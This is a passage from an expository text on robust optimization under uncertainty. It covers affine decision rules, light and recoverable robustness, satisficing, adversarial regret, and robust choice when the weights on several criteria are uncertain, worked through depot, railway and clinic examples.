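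At the 2.5% level, waiting lowers the worst-case cost by only 0.5%, but the best affine rule costs 3.8% less on average than the fixed plan. A planner who used the solver's first answer would miss nearly all of that saving. The worst-case objective doesn't penalize a rule for wasting money when demand is low, as long as the total stays below the worst-case cost. At the 20% level, the least efficient of the optimal rules costs 21.9% more on average than the best one, and up to 59.4% more for some demand patterns.

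To find the best rule, de Ruiter and colleagues first minimize the worst-case cost, then minimize the cost at expected demand without raising the worst-case cost. The average costs reported in the original 2004 paper match those of this rule, although that paper didn't mention a second step. De Ruiter and colleagues couldn't get such a good rule in one step with any solver setting they tried. Minimizing average cost from the start, while still protecting every constraint, gives almost the same result. At 20%, the average falls by 11 and the worst case rises by 25.

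*Joint Production-Inventory*, an example from the optimization software package RSOME, also gets a worst-case cost of 44,273 at 20%, with a starting stock of 500 units. In *Optimal "here-and-now" decisions in multi-stage robust optimisation*, Heslenfeld (2021) found no starting stock stated in the original paper, assumed 1,250 units and got 42,569.

### How much fixed plans and affine rules can lose

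Dimitris Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal showed that fixed plans do reasonably well when the uncertainty set is symmetric. Suppose the plan has to cover uncertain requirements, costs are never negative, and the planner can scale up any decision. The planner first finds the best decisions for the center of the set. If no requirement in the set is more than s times its value at the center, multiplying those decisions by s covers every case. The resulting fixed plan therefore costs at most s times as much as the best adjustable one.

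For a symmetric set of non-negative requirements, s is at most 2, because a requirement more than twice its central value would have a negative mirror image. The set in the ten-unit example is far from symmetric. Its center is 10/n units of each product and each corner is 10 units of a single product, so s is n, and the fixed plan is in fact n times as expensive.

Affine rules usually do much better than that. Nemirovski's lecture describes a test on 768 randomly generated inventory problems with one product and ten periods, small enough for dynamic programming to find the optimum. The best affine rule matched the optimum in every case, while the best fixed plan matched it in only 38%. In another 40%, either no fixed plan was feasible (15% of all cases) or the best one cost at least twice the optimum.

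Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo later proved that affine rules are optimal for a class of problems like these, with one product and a box uncertainty set. The result doesn't extend to several products or to limits on cumulative orders. It also applies only to worst-case cost. When the aim is to minimize average cost, more general rules often cost significantly less.

An affine rule can gain nothing from waiting, even when a nonlinear rule does. The problem is to minimize x subject to y ≥ |u₁| and x ≥ y + |0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂|, where (u₁, u₂) lies in a circle of radius 1 and y can depend on (u₁, u₂). The rule y = |u₁| gives a worst case of 1.79. An affine rule has the same average value over every pair of opposite points. At (1, 0) and (−1, 0), y must be at least 1, so that average is at least 1. At (0.6, 0.8) and its opposite, y still averages at least 1 and the second term equals 1, so x must be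 at least 2. A fixed y = 1 also gives a worst case of 2.

In the worst two-stage covering problems, the loss from using affine rules grows with the square root of m, the number of uncertain requirements. El Housni and Goyal (2017) contrast this bound with the near-optimal performance of affine rules in most experiments. *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* (El Housni and Goyal, 2018) explains part of the difference. For budgeted sets, affine rules cost at most a constant times log n / log log n as much as the best adjustable plan, where n is the number of later decision variables. If n and m are both 10,000, this ratio is about 4, while √m is 100, though the unknown constants make the comparison rough. Feige and colleagues had already shown that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly.

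The proof divides the uncertain requirements into cheap and expensive ones, using a threshold that depends on the optimal cost. As the cheap requirements appear, the rule responds in proportion to their size, while a fixed plan covers all the expensive ones in advance. With the right threshold, the two parts together stay within the bound. El Housni and Goyal also use this construction in a faster algorithm. With 200 requirements and 200 later decisions, finding the best affine rule takes more than an hour on average, while their method takes less than two minutes and finds a solution that costs at most 15% more.

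The result holds only if later decisions never make a requirement harder to meet. Moving stock from one depot to another makes requirements easier to meet at the second but harder at the first. With such decisions, the loss from affine rules can be unlimited, even for a budgeted set.

### Rules that bend

A planner can make affine rules more flexible by adding functions of the data to the rules' inputs. If the inputs include the positive and negative parts of each number, a rule that is affine in these inputs can have a kink at zero, which is enough to reach 1.79 in the circle example. If they include the products of pairs of numbers, the rule can be quadratic in the original data.

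The difficulty is now in the set, which has to describe the added data as well. With quadratic rules, the problem is still solvable when the original set is an ellipsoid but is intractable in general when it is a box. For a box with fixed recourse, Nemirovski also shows that a rule that adds up separate functions of each uncertain number can't do better than an affine rule in the worst case, however complicated those functions are. More elaborate rules are therefore most likely to help when the set links the uncertain numbers or when the planner cares about average cost.

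Affine rules are still used in practice. *Decision support for sales and operations planning under asymmetric power* (Löffel et al., 2026) uses them in a model of a company's annual budget talks, in which the sales and supply divisions agree on guaranteed volumes. The rules represent how far the company can still adjust its plans after the talks.

### Replanning and irreversible choices

Planners can solve the problem again each period with the latest data and carry out only the current decision, rather than follow the rule they chose at the start. When de Ruiter and colleagues did this in the inventory experiment, the difference in average cost between the best and worst optimal rules at 20% uncertainty shrank from 21.9% to 0.1%. Almost all the decisions that couldn't wait were the same under every optimal rule, so the planner could correct the rest later.

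That won't work if the worst case leaves the early decision open. In a second example from de Ruiter and colleagues, the planner first chooses x between 0 and 1 and later earns ax plus the proceeds of another decision, where a is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In the worst case a is zero, so x doesn't affect profit and a solver may return x = 0. If the uncertain numbers are evenly spread, choosing x = 0 reduces the average profit from 1.33 to 0.83, even if the planner makes the later decision perfectly. Before making an irreversible choice, a planner therefore needs the second step or some other way to break ties.

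Replanning can also conflict with the original uncertainty set. A plan is *time consistent* if a planner who solves the problem again later would still want to follow it. Suppose a warehouse manager assumes that demand will be high in at most three of 24 periods, and all three occur in the first two months. The original set now rules out any more high periods, so the original rule no longer calls for extra stock. A manager who replans and allows for three more will want more stock than the rule provided, and may be unable to get it in time. Separate limits for each period avoid the conflict, but they turn the set back into a box.

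Adjustable models also assume that the planner knows in advance what information each decision can use. In a construction project, however, the available information depends on earlier decisions. Nemirovski gives the example of a factory with two facilities, where the manager can pay to shorten any job. Before paying to speed up staff training at the second facility, the manager would like to know how long the work at the first one took. But whether that work is finished by then depends partly on which jobs the manager paid to shorten. Letting the information depend on the plan makes the problem extremely complicated.

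Nemirovski compromises by letting each decision depend only on jobs that must be finished before it. Spending on training at the second facility can then respond to delays in delivering the equipment, building that facility and installing the equipment there, but not to anything that happens only at the first facility. This keeps the problem manageable but ignores some information that the manager will often have. It also gives the manager no reason to do a job early just to learn how long such jobs take, because what each decision can depend on is fixed before the project starts.

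## Partial protection and graceful failure

Postponing some decisions reduces how much protection worsens the objective, but the plan must still satisfy every constraint for all data in the uncertainty set, and it still has no guarantee outside that set. Many planners would accept less protection inside the set but want more outside it. A railway can tolerate a train running three minutes late, but it would like some control over what happens when a delay is longer than the planners assumed.

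Suppose two depots each expect demand of 100 kg, but demand could rise by up to 40 kg at the first and 10 kg at the second. Stock costs $1 a kilogram. The nominal plan stocks only the expected demand and costs $200. The strict plan stocks 140 kg and 110 kg to cover every possible demand. It costs $250, so its price of robustness is 25%.

### Capping the loss

With *light robustness*, which Fischetti and Monaci (2009), in *Light Robustness*, introduced, the planner starts by fixing the price. If the nominal problem is to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, and its best value is z*, the light version is

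minimize w₁γ₁ + ... + wₘγₘ, subject to Ax − γ ≤ b − β, c·x ≤ (1 + δ)z* and 0 ≤ γ ≤ β.

Here δ is the largest loss the planner will accept, βᵢ is the safety margin the planner would like in constraint i, and γᵢ is how far the plan falls short of that margin. The optimizer minimizes these shortfalls, weighted by their importance wᵢ. The plan satisfies the nominal constraints because γᵢ can't exceed βᵢ. If βᵢ is large enough to cover the whole uncertainty set, constraint i fails by at most γᵢ for any data in the set.

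For the depots, a cap of 10% leaves $20 for extra stock, which buys 20 kg. Full protection needs 50 kg, so 30 kg will be missing however the planner divides the 20 kg. With equal weights, every division is therefore equally good. If a missing kilogram at the second depot counts double, the light plan protects that depot fully and stocks 110 kg at each depot.

The choice of weights also matters in real timetables, where the safety margins are buffer minutes. Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette (2007), in *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable*, tested light robustness on four lines of the Italian railway company Trenitalia, with 33 to 127 trains each. They started from an existing timetable, kept the order of the trains, and allowed a fixed loss of efficiency, a score that falls as trains deviate from their ideal times. They then simulated random delays averaging 5%.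 Their benchmark was a stochastic model that directly minimizes total delay over 50 sampled scenarios.

| Efficiency loss allowed | Total delay in minutes, light robustness | Total delay in minutes, benchmark | Extra delay with light robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,346 | 49,628 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 47,501 | 46,537 | 2.1% |
| 5% | 41,765 | 40,041 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 37,398 | 34,762 | 7.6% |
| 20% | 31,429 | 27,235 | 15.4% |

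Under light robustness, giving up 5% of efficiency cut the delay by 17%. The method took about three seconds for all four lines, while the benchmark took nearly three hours. Light robustness performed close to the benchmark when the allowed loss of efficiency was small, which is the realistic case, but fell behind as the allowed loss grew.

These results depend on weights that reflect how delays spread. A disturbance early in a trip can delay every later stop, so Fischetti and colleagues gave a missing buffer a weight of k + 1 if k more events followed it. Equal weights gave significantly worse results. In a simplified stochastic model, at a 10% loss of efficiency, equal weights left 40,448 minutes of delay and the unequal weights left 35,398. With equal weights, the average buffer minute came about halfway through the trip, whereas the benchmark put it about a fifth of the way in. Spreading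 buffers in proportion to running time, which is common practice, worked about as badly as equal weights.

The simulated delays came from the same distribution that the researchers used to set the desired buffers, so the test doesn't show how the timetables would perform under other kinds of delay. Keeping the order of the trains fixed seems to have mattered little. When Fischetti and colleagues let the solver change it, delay under light robustness fell by at most 4.3%.

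One argument for light robustness is that managers find it easier to state an acceptable loss than an uncertainty set. *Generalized light robustness and the trade-off between robustness and nominal quality* (Schöbel, 2014) extends the idea to other problems and studies the whole trade-off, so managers can see how much robustness a given loss allows before they settle on a cap.

### Plans that can be repaired

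Suppose a train journey has ten legs, and at most one of them will be delayed, by up to five minutes. A strictly robust timetable adds five minutes to every leg, or 50 in all, although the journey can't need more than five. In *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues conclude that strict robustness is necessarily too conservative for timetables. They also observe that railways already build in some slack and repair the timetable during the day, but don't plan the two together.

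Under *recoverable robustness*, the planner fixes a set of scenarios and a class of permitted repair procedures. The optimizer then looks for a pair (x, A), consisting of a plan and a procedure, with the lowest nominal cost f(x) such that

A(x, s) is feasible in scenario s, for every s in the set.

The repair is guaranteed to work in every scenario in the set. If the only permitted procedure is to leave the plan alone, this is strict robustness. If the procedure is unlimited, it can solve the whole problem again once the scenario is known, and planning ahead has little point. The planner can limit the actions, for example by allowing no train to arrive more than ten minutes late, or limit the computing effort, since a dispatcher may have only seconds to respond. The planner can also make the maximum repair cost λ a variable and minimize f(x) + g(λ), where g penalizes allowing more expensive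 repairs.

In the depot example, suppose demand can rise at only one depot at a time. The strict plan still costs $250, because each depot must stock enough for its own highest demand. If a van can move up to 10 kg between the depots once demand is known, stocks of 140 kg and 100 kg are enough and cost $240. Whenever demand rises at the second depot, the first has 40 kg to spare.

This flexibility makes the problem larger. Goerigk and Schöbel (2010) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling* that the basic model needs a repaired timetable for every scenario. With 1,000 train movements and stops, that means 1,000 repaired timetables if any one may run late, and almost 500,000 if any two may run late together. But if bad weather could slow every train by up to the same percentage, one repaired timetable for the worst case is enough. When Goerigk and Schöbel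 compared the methods on a real network, the best choice depended on whether delays were small and widespread or large and few.

The guarantee also holds only if staff can carry out the repair. If the van is out of service on the day demand rises at the second depot, the recoverable plan leaves that depot 10 kg short, while the strict plan doesn't.

### Guarantees that weaken with distance

Recoverable robustness still promises nothing for data outside the set. The *globalized robust counterpart*, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe, extends a weaker guarantee beyond it. The planner fixes a normal range for the data and a sensitivity α, then minimizes the usual objective subject to

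violation of the constraint ≤ α × (distance of the data from the normal range).

Inside the normal range the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold. Outside it, the violation can be at most α times the distance. The planner can set a different α for each group of data, to be stricter about errors that seem more likely or more harmful.

For linear constraints, the condition is equivalent to two simpler ones that don't require checking every possible distance. The decision must satisfy the constraint throughout the normal range, and one unit of error in any direction in which the data can leave that range must raise the left-hand side by at most α.

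Suppose one scale weighs all the parcels for the van that can carry 100 kg, and each parcel normally weighs up to 22 kg. If the dispatcher wants the overload to be at most 3 kg for every kilogram by which each parcel exceeds 22 kg, the van can carry only three parcels. Four parcels would meet this condition as long as each weighed no more than 34 kg, but the basic model rules them out because it puts no limit on how far the data can deviate. A planner who knows that parcels never weigh more than 30 kg would leave one parcel behind unnecessarily.

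In 2010 Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown proposed a *soft robust* model that also varies the protection inside the set. They applied it to uncertainty about a probability distribution. The planner draws nested sets around the estimated distribution and allows a larger shortfall in the larger sets. An investor might insist on no expected loss if the estimate is nearly right, and tolerate an expected loss of up to 2% if it is far off.

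### Fixing a target

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, do without a normal range. Their planner fixes a target cost f₀, usually a little above the nominal cost, and solves

minimize α, subject to f(x, p) ≤ f₀ + α·d(p₀, p) for every possible p,

where p₀ is the prediction and d measures how far the true data p are from it. The number α is the plan's fragility, the rate at which its cost may exceed the target as the prediction gets worse. If the prediction is off by γ, the cost is at most f₀ + αγ. With the globalized counterpart the planner chooses the sensitivity and minimizes the cost, and here it is the other way round.

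For the two depots, the planner could set a spending target of $220 and find the smallest α such that the shortage at each depot is at most α times the rise in demand there. The best plan stocks 116 kg and 104 kg. If demand rises by the full 40 kg and 10 kg, the shortages are 24 kg and 6 kg, so α is 0.6. The light plan with double weight on the second depot also costs $220. It never leaves the second depot short, but it could leave the first 30 kg short.

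Long and colleagues report that satisficing improved out-of-sample performance on a portfolio problem and on a problem of stocking a network of locations. Its supporters also say that it needs less information than a robust model. Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, make this argument for a seller with only a rough idea of what buyers will pay. A robust seller has to specify exactly how wrong that idea could be, while a satisficing seller names a revenue target. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, tie the target to the cost the planner would get by treating the prediction as exact. The target then sets how much to give up, much like the cap in light robustness, so choosing it need not be as arbitrary as choosing a set.

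A looser rule, which policy analysts call "robust satisficing", favors policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures without assigning probabilities to those futures. In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether the rule appeals to its users because they have unstated probabilities in mind. The same question arises for the formula above, because tolerating larger losses further from the prediction makes most sense if large errors are rarer than small ones.

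### Predictions without error bounds

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) questions how well robust, regret and satisficing methods work with forecasts from modern machine-learning models. These forecasts, which the paper calls *wild*, are often accurate but come with no useful error bound. A model might usually predict a depot's load to within 10 kg, while the only provable limit on its error is 10,000 kg.

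A robust planner who uses the provable limit gets a guarantee that is true but uninformative. In some problems, even a small radius is too large. Kurtz and van Parys give the example of choosing a hub to minimize the average squared distance to customers. Suppose customers could live anywhere within 1,000 km of a central point, and the predicted distribution may be off by an average of 1 km per customer. Then no hub can guarantee an average squared distance below 500 square kilometers, which is what the average would be if every customer lived about 22 km from the hub. This is because, in the worst case, a few customers live at the far edge of the region, where their squared distances are enormous. If the region is ten times as wide, this lower limit is ten times as high.

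The planner can choose a smaller radius that does well in tests, but Kurtz and van Parys found in their experiments that the resulting uncertainty sets contained none of the data, so the worst-case guarantee never applied.

Defenders of robust optimization reply that an uncertainty set can contain none of the data and still keep the violation probability low, for example when the errors are independent. They also reply that a planner with a record of the model's past errors can get a bound from conformal prediction, as long as new cases resemble the recorded ones.

 

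*Regret* is the gap between what a plan costs and what the best plan for the actual data would have cost. Minimizing the largest regret is a common alternative to the worst-case rule. Kurtz and van Parys show that it can be less cautious than ignoring the uncertainty, although many people consider it a milder form of caution. Suppose a depot expects a load of 100 kg, but the load could be anywhere from 50 to 150 kg. Capacity costs $1 a kilogram, and each kilogram of overflow costs $1.50.

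| Plan | Capacity | Cost if load is 100 kg | Cost if load is 150 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 kg | $100 | $175 |
| Robust, radius 50 kg | 150 kg | $150 | $150 |
| Smallest largest regret | 83.3 kg | $108.3 | $183.3 |
| Satisficing, target $110 | 110 kg | $110 | $170 |

The regret plan costs $8.30 more than the nominal plan both when the prediction is right and in the worst case. The regret rule still picks it because the rule counts unused capacity on days with light loads as a loss like any other, and the nominal plan wastes $50 on unused capacity when the load is 50 kg. In the hub example, if customers could live anywhere, the regret rule picks the nominal location. In a bounded version of the problem, it picks a location with a higher worst-case cost than the nominal location at every radius.

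Whether this is a fault depends on what the planner wants. If every load from 50 to 150 kg is equally likely, the nominal plan costs $118.80 on average and the regret plan $116.70, and no other capacity has a lower average cost than the regret plan. Regret can also remain informative when worst-case cost does not. In the hub example, the largest regret is at most the square of the radius, even if the region has no boundary and the worst-case cost is infinite. The criticism therefore applies mainly to planners who chose the regret rule for protection against bad outcomes. A practical drawback is that minimizing regret is NP-hard even for linear problems.

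### Satisficing as robust optimization

The satisficing plan in the table, a capacity of 110 kg, is also the robust plan for a radius of 10 kg. The same is true of the two depots, where stocks of 116 kg and 104 kg are the strict plan for rises of up to 16 kg and 4 kg, each 40% of its original range.

Kurtz and van Parys prove that this is common. If the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the data, and the sets involved are convex and bounded, at least one optimal satisficing plan is an ordinary robust plan for some radius. The reason is clearest when the worst-case cost at radius γ is N(x) + γS(x), where N is the nominal cost and S is the plan's sensitivity to errors. If errors can be arbitrarily large, satisficing means minimizing S(x) while keeping N(x) at or below the target. Lagrange's method replaces that limit with a weight λ on the nominal cost, so the planner minimizes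 S(x) + λN(x). Dividing by λ gives N(x) + S(x)/λ, which is the robust problem with radius 1/λ. Choosing a target therefore indirectly sets a radius. In a version of the hub example, a target 4% above the nominal cost gives the same location as a radius of 0.1.

Satisficing can also have no solution. Its guarantee grows linearly with the error, so it fails if the worst-case cost grows faster. In the hub example with no boundary, no value of α is large enough.

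Supporters of satisficing can answer that the theorem requires convexity, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions such as choosing a route. They can also point out that the satisficing guarantee covers errors of every size, while the robust guarantee covers only errors within the radius. But when both methods give the same plan, it performs the same whichever method produced it, and anyone can work out its costs beyond the radius. The remaining difference is convenience, since a manager who can't say how wrong a forecast might be may still know how much the firm can afford to spend.

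### Staying close to the best robust cost

Kurtz and van Parys propose a method that doesn't commit to one radius. They define the *adversarial regret* of a plan at radius γ as its worst-case cost at that radius minus the lowest worst-case cost that any plan could achieve there:

A(x, γ) = max over p in U(γ) of f(x, p) − min over x′ of max over p in U(γ) of f(x′, p).

Ordinary regret compares a plan with one chosen by somebody who knows the data. Adversarial regret compares it with one chosen by somebody who knows only how large the error could be, so the plan gets no credit for exploiting lucky outcomes. Their method, *globalized adversarial regret optimization* or GARO, is to

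minimize α, subject to A(x, γ) ≤ α·φ(γ) for every radius γ in a chosen range.

The planner fixes the range and the function φ, which sets how quickly the permitted gap grows. If φ is always 1, the plan's worst-case cost is within α of the best possible at every radius. If φ is the best robust cost, the gap is at most a fraction α of that cost.

For the single depot, the best robust cost at radius γ is 100 + γ dollars. With radii from 0 to 50 kg and φ equal to 1, the GARO plan has a capacity of 116.7 kg, and its cost is never more than $16.70 above the best robust cost. The largest such gap is $20 for the satisficing plan, $25 for the nominal plan, $33.30 for the regret plan and $50 for the robust plan. No other plan has a smaller gap than the GARO plan at every radius.

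The constraint covers infinitely many radii, but the planner often needs to check only the smallest and largest. This is enough when the worst-case cost of every plan is a straight line in γ, as it is for many linear problems, and φ is constant or curves downward. GARO then amounts to balancing the nominal cost against the cost at the largest radius, which planners have done in other ways for years.

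The planner therefore still has to choose a largest radius, and the choice can matter a lot. If the depot's largest radius is 500 kg instead of 50 kg, the capacity with φ equal to 1 rises from 116.7 kg to 266.7 kg, and the guaranteed gap rises to $166.70. The relative version's capacity rises only from 112.5 kg to 138.5 kg, and it stays below 150 kg however large the radius becomes. Its guarantee weakens from 12.5% above the best robust cost to 38.5%, and approaches 50% as the radius grows. At least in this example, the relative version is more useful when predictions can be far off.

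Kurtz and van Parys don't guarantee that α will be small. A large α means that no single plan stays close to the best robust cost at every radius, which is worth knowing before relying on the plan. They prove a good bound for the case where the cost is the distance between an estimate and the truth, and the statistician has several estimators suited to data of different quality. In that case, α is at most 1 with high probability. The resulting error bound is about twice the one available to somebody who knew the quality of the data, which matches a result Oleg Lepskii published in 1993.

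In other cases, neither standard choice of φ works. If the hub's customers could live anywhere along an endless road, the absolute gap grows without limit for every location, and the relative guarantee is meaningless because the best robust cost is infinite. Kurtz and van Parys then use φ(γ) = (1 + γ)^q with q ≥ 2, which keeps the guarantee tight for small errors and loosens it quickly for large ones. With q = 2, every location within one unit of the predicted one is equally good by this measure, so the planner has to choose among them on other grounds.

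## Uncertain weights on several criteria

So far the planner has known what makes a result good and has been unsure only about the facts. In many decisions, the facts are easier to settle than how much each criterion should count. A clinic can work out how long patients will wait under each appointment schedule, but its staff may disagree about how much an hour of waiting matters compared with an hour of overtime. These criteria are competing goals, unlike constraints that a plan meets or breaks, each with its own risk.

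### Three options and one weight

Suppose a planner scores options on several criteria, where higher is better. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An option is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no other option dominates it. For example, suppose there are two criteria, and option A scores 10 and 2, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 3 and 9. All three are efficient, so the planner can't choose among them without deciding how much each criterion matters.

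The usual way to do this is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the first criterion has weight w, the options are worth

A = 2 + 8w, B = 6, C = 9 − 6w.

The planner's best estimate of w is 0.6, which makes A worth 6.8, B worth 6 and C worth 5.4. The nominal choice is therefore A.

Suppose the estimate could be wrong by up to δ in either direction. The lowest value of A is then 6.8 − 8δ and the lowest value of C is 5.4 − 6δ, while B is always worth 6. The worst-case rule chooses A when δ is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, A and B tie in the worst case, but A is better for every other weight in the set, so the rule still keeps A if ties are broken by comparing the options on those other weights, as *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends. Above 0.1 the rule switches to B, and the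 price of robustness is 0.8 out of 6.8, or 12%.

After the switch, increasing δ causes no further loss, because B is worth 6 whatever the weight. Hu and Mehrotra (2012) show in *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations* that a similar pattern holds generally. As a weight set expands evenly around an estimate, the rate at which the best achievable worst case worsens never increases.

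Minimizing the largest regret gives a different answer. The table shows the options when δ is 0.3, so that w lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Option | Value if w = 0.3 | Value if w = 0.9 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.2 |
| C | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The regret rule keeps picking A until δ reaches about 0.37. If w is 0.9, B scores 3.2 points less than A. The regret rule counts that difference in full, but the worst-case rule doesn't count it because B's score is no lower at that weight than at any other.

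Option B is the best choice at only one weight, 0.5, where all three options are worth 6. If B scored 5.9 on both criteria, it would still be efficient, but no single weight would select it. The worst-case rule would still choose it once δ exceeded about 0.11. The same thing happens in a more realistic problem that Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. Of eleven efficient ways of running an emergency department, four are not optimal for any fixed weight, yet the robust rule can select one of them. A planner who made a shortlist by trying different weights would have missed that option.

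### Larger sets of weights

If the planner knows nothing about the weights, the set contains every possible combination of them. A weighted average of an option's scores can't be lower than its lowest score, and it equals that score when all the weight is on it. An option's worst-case value is therefore its lowest score, and the rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Here that is B, with a lowest score of 6, compared with 3 for C and 2 for A.

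This is an extreme form of caution. The rule ranks scores of (6, 6) above (100, 5.9) and equal to (6, 100). Even a little information about the weights helps a lot. If each weight must be at least 0.05, the lowest value of (100, 5.9) is 10.6 and the lowest value of (6, 100) is 10.7, so both beat (6, 6).

With n criteria, the planner might know only that each weight wᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. Together with the requirement that the weights add up to 1, these limits define a polyhedron. Hu and Mehrotra show how to reformulate the robust problem for such sets, and the method is the same duality that made the budgeted margin linear. For a decision x with scores fᵢ(x), the lowest weighted sum equals the largest value of

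q + (L₁y₁ + ... + Lₙyₙ) − (U₁z₁ + ... + Uₙzₙ),

subject to q + yᵢ − zᵢ = fᵢ(x) for every i, with no yᵢ or zᵢ below zero. To see that this expression never exceeds the weighted sum, replace each score in the sum with q + yᵢ − zᵢ. The weights add up to 1, so the q terms add up to q. Each wᵢyᵢ is at least Lᵢyᵢ, and each wᵢzᵢ is at most Uᵢzᵢ. Strong duality says that the best choice of q, y and z closes the gap.

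For option A with w between 0.5 and 0.7, setting q = 2 and y₁ = 8 gives 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, the value of A at the lowest weight. Because the planner also maximizes over x, a solver can choose x, q, y and z together. If the scores and the other constraints are linear in x, the whole problem is an ordinary linear program.

Boresta and colleagues applied Hu and Mehrotra's model to a clinic session with seven patients. The criteria were patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. AI language models, prompted to represent intake staff, a provider and a scheduler, rated the importance of each criterion. In the weight set, each weight could range from its 5th to its 95th percentile. In one case, the schedule based on average weights had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime, while the robust schedule had 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime.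 The robust schedule was 3.18% worse at the average weights and 4.37% better in the worst case. The two methods chose different schedules in ten of 16 combinations of clinic conditions and ways of obtaining the weights. Some of this caution may be unnecessary, because limiting each weight separately allows combinations that none of the language models gave, much as a box set does for data.

### Uncertain scores

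The scores may be uncertain as well as the weights. With one criterion, the worst case is a single number, but with several, different scenarios may be worst for different criteria. The simplest approach is to take the worst value of each criterion separately and compare the resulting lists of scores, as *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) does.

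Suppose option D scores (8, 4) in one scenario and (4, 8) in the other, while option E always scores (5, 5). Taking the worst case for each criterion separately gives D a score of (4, 4), so E dominates it. But D never scores (4, 4), and a planner who weights the criteria equally gets 6 from D in both scenarios and only 5 from E.

In 2014, Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel proposed a definition that avoids this by comparing whole sets of outcomes. A rival rules out an option if each of the rival's possible outcomes dominates at least one of the option's. An option that no rival rules out is *robust efficient*. E's outcome, (5, 5), dominates neither of D's, (8, 4) and (4, 8), so D remains robust efficient. If D's two scores varied independently, D could score (4, 4), and E would rule it out under either definition.

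A planner can find robust efficient options by fixing the weights and maximizing the worst-case weighted sum, or by setting a minimum for each criterion but one and optimizing the last. But Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2013) point out in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* that neither method can find all of them. *Multicriteria Adjustable Robustness* (2024) extends the weighted-sum method to wait-and-see decisions. The planner must then solve a three-stage problem, but gets a bound on the weighted sum that holds in every scenario.

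### Sets of utility functions

A weighted sum assumes that each extra point on a criterion is worth the same as the last. People rarely value money that way, so economists use a *utility function* u, which can curve, and rank gambles by their expected utility. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) consider a planner who doesn't know u. They keep every utility function that fits the decision maker's stated preferences, and choose the decision whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. This approach is now called *preference-robust optimization*. It also suits groups. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) notes that the uncertainty may come from stakeholders who can't reach a consensus.

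Suppose an investor can have $30 for certain or a 40% chance of $100. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4. If the planner knows only that the investor is risk averse, meaning u is concave, u(30) could be as low as 0.3, so the rule picks the gamble.

Now the investor says that $40 for certain is better than a coin toss for $100, so u(40) is at least 0.5. Because u is concave, u(30) is at least three quarters of u(40), so it is at least 0.375. The rule still picks the gamble. If the investor says the same about $35, u(30) must be at least about 0.43, and the rule picks the $30. Without the assumption that u is concave, u(30) could still be zero after both answers.

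### Questions that shrink the set

Each answer adds an inequality that removes part of the set, so the choice of questions matters. In the A, B and C example with w between 0.3 and 0.9, the planner could ask whether gaining 4 points on the first criterion is worth losing 6 on the second. The trade is worthwhile only if 4w is at least 6(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.6. If the answer is yes, the worst-case rule picks A, with a guaranteed value of 6.8, and if it is no, the rule picks B. With a single unknown weight, ten questions that each halve the range make it about 1,000 times narrower.

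Progress is slower when there are many unknowns. Toubia and colleagues developed the *polyhedral method* to learn how much consumers value each feature of a product. It uses the shape of the remaining set to choose questions. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to utility functions of unknown shape. It approximates u with straight segments and treats the rise over each segment as an unknown. These rises can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the possible lists of rises form a polyhedron.

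Before each question, the method finds a central point of the polyhedron and the polyhedron's approximate longest direction. It then looks for a sure amount and a gamble for which the points of indifference form a flat cut through the center, as nearly perpendicular as possible to the longest direction. Either choice removes a substantial part of the polyhedron along that direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated investor with a known utility function, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

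| Questions | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest range of possible utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

After ten questions, the central estimate was never off by more than about a fifth of the scale, but the set still allowed almost any utility for at least one amount of money. Even after 100 questions, more than most people would answer, the widest range was 29% of the scale. The estimate therefore becomes useful much sooner than the set becomes small, and a planner who protects against the whole set will be cautious for a long time.

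To reduce this conservatism, Zhang and colleagues borrow the idea of a budget. One version lets only Γ of the rises vary over their full range and fixes the others at the central estimate. A second narrows the ranges by different proportions, so with nine segments and a middle setting, one rise keeps its full range and the most restricted keeps a third. In tests on monthly returns of ten market indices, portfolios based on 50 questions mostly ended with about as much wealth as those based on the true utility function, but full protection gave a noticeably different result for one of the three functions tested.

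A budget is harder to justify here than for parcel weights. Errors in parcel weights are independent and partly cancel, but there is no similar reason to expect a person's utility function to differ from the estimate in only a few places. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that either version may exclude the true function.

### Wrong and inconsistent answers

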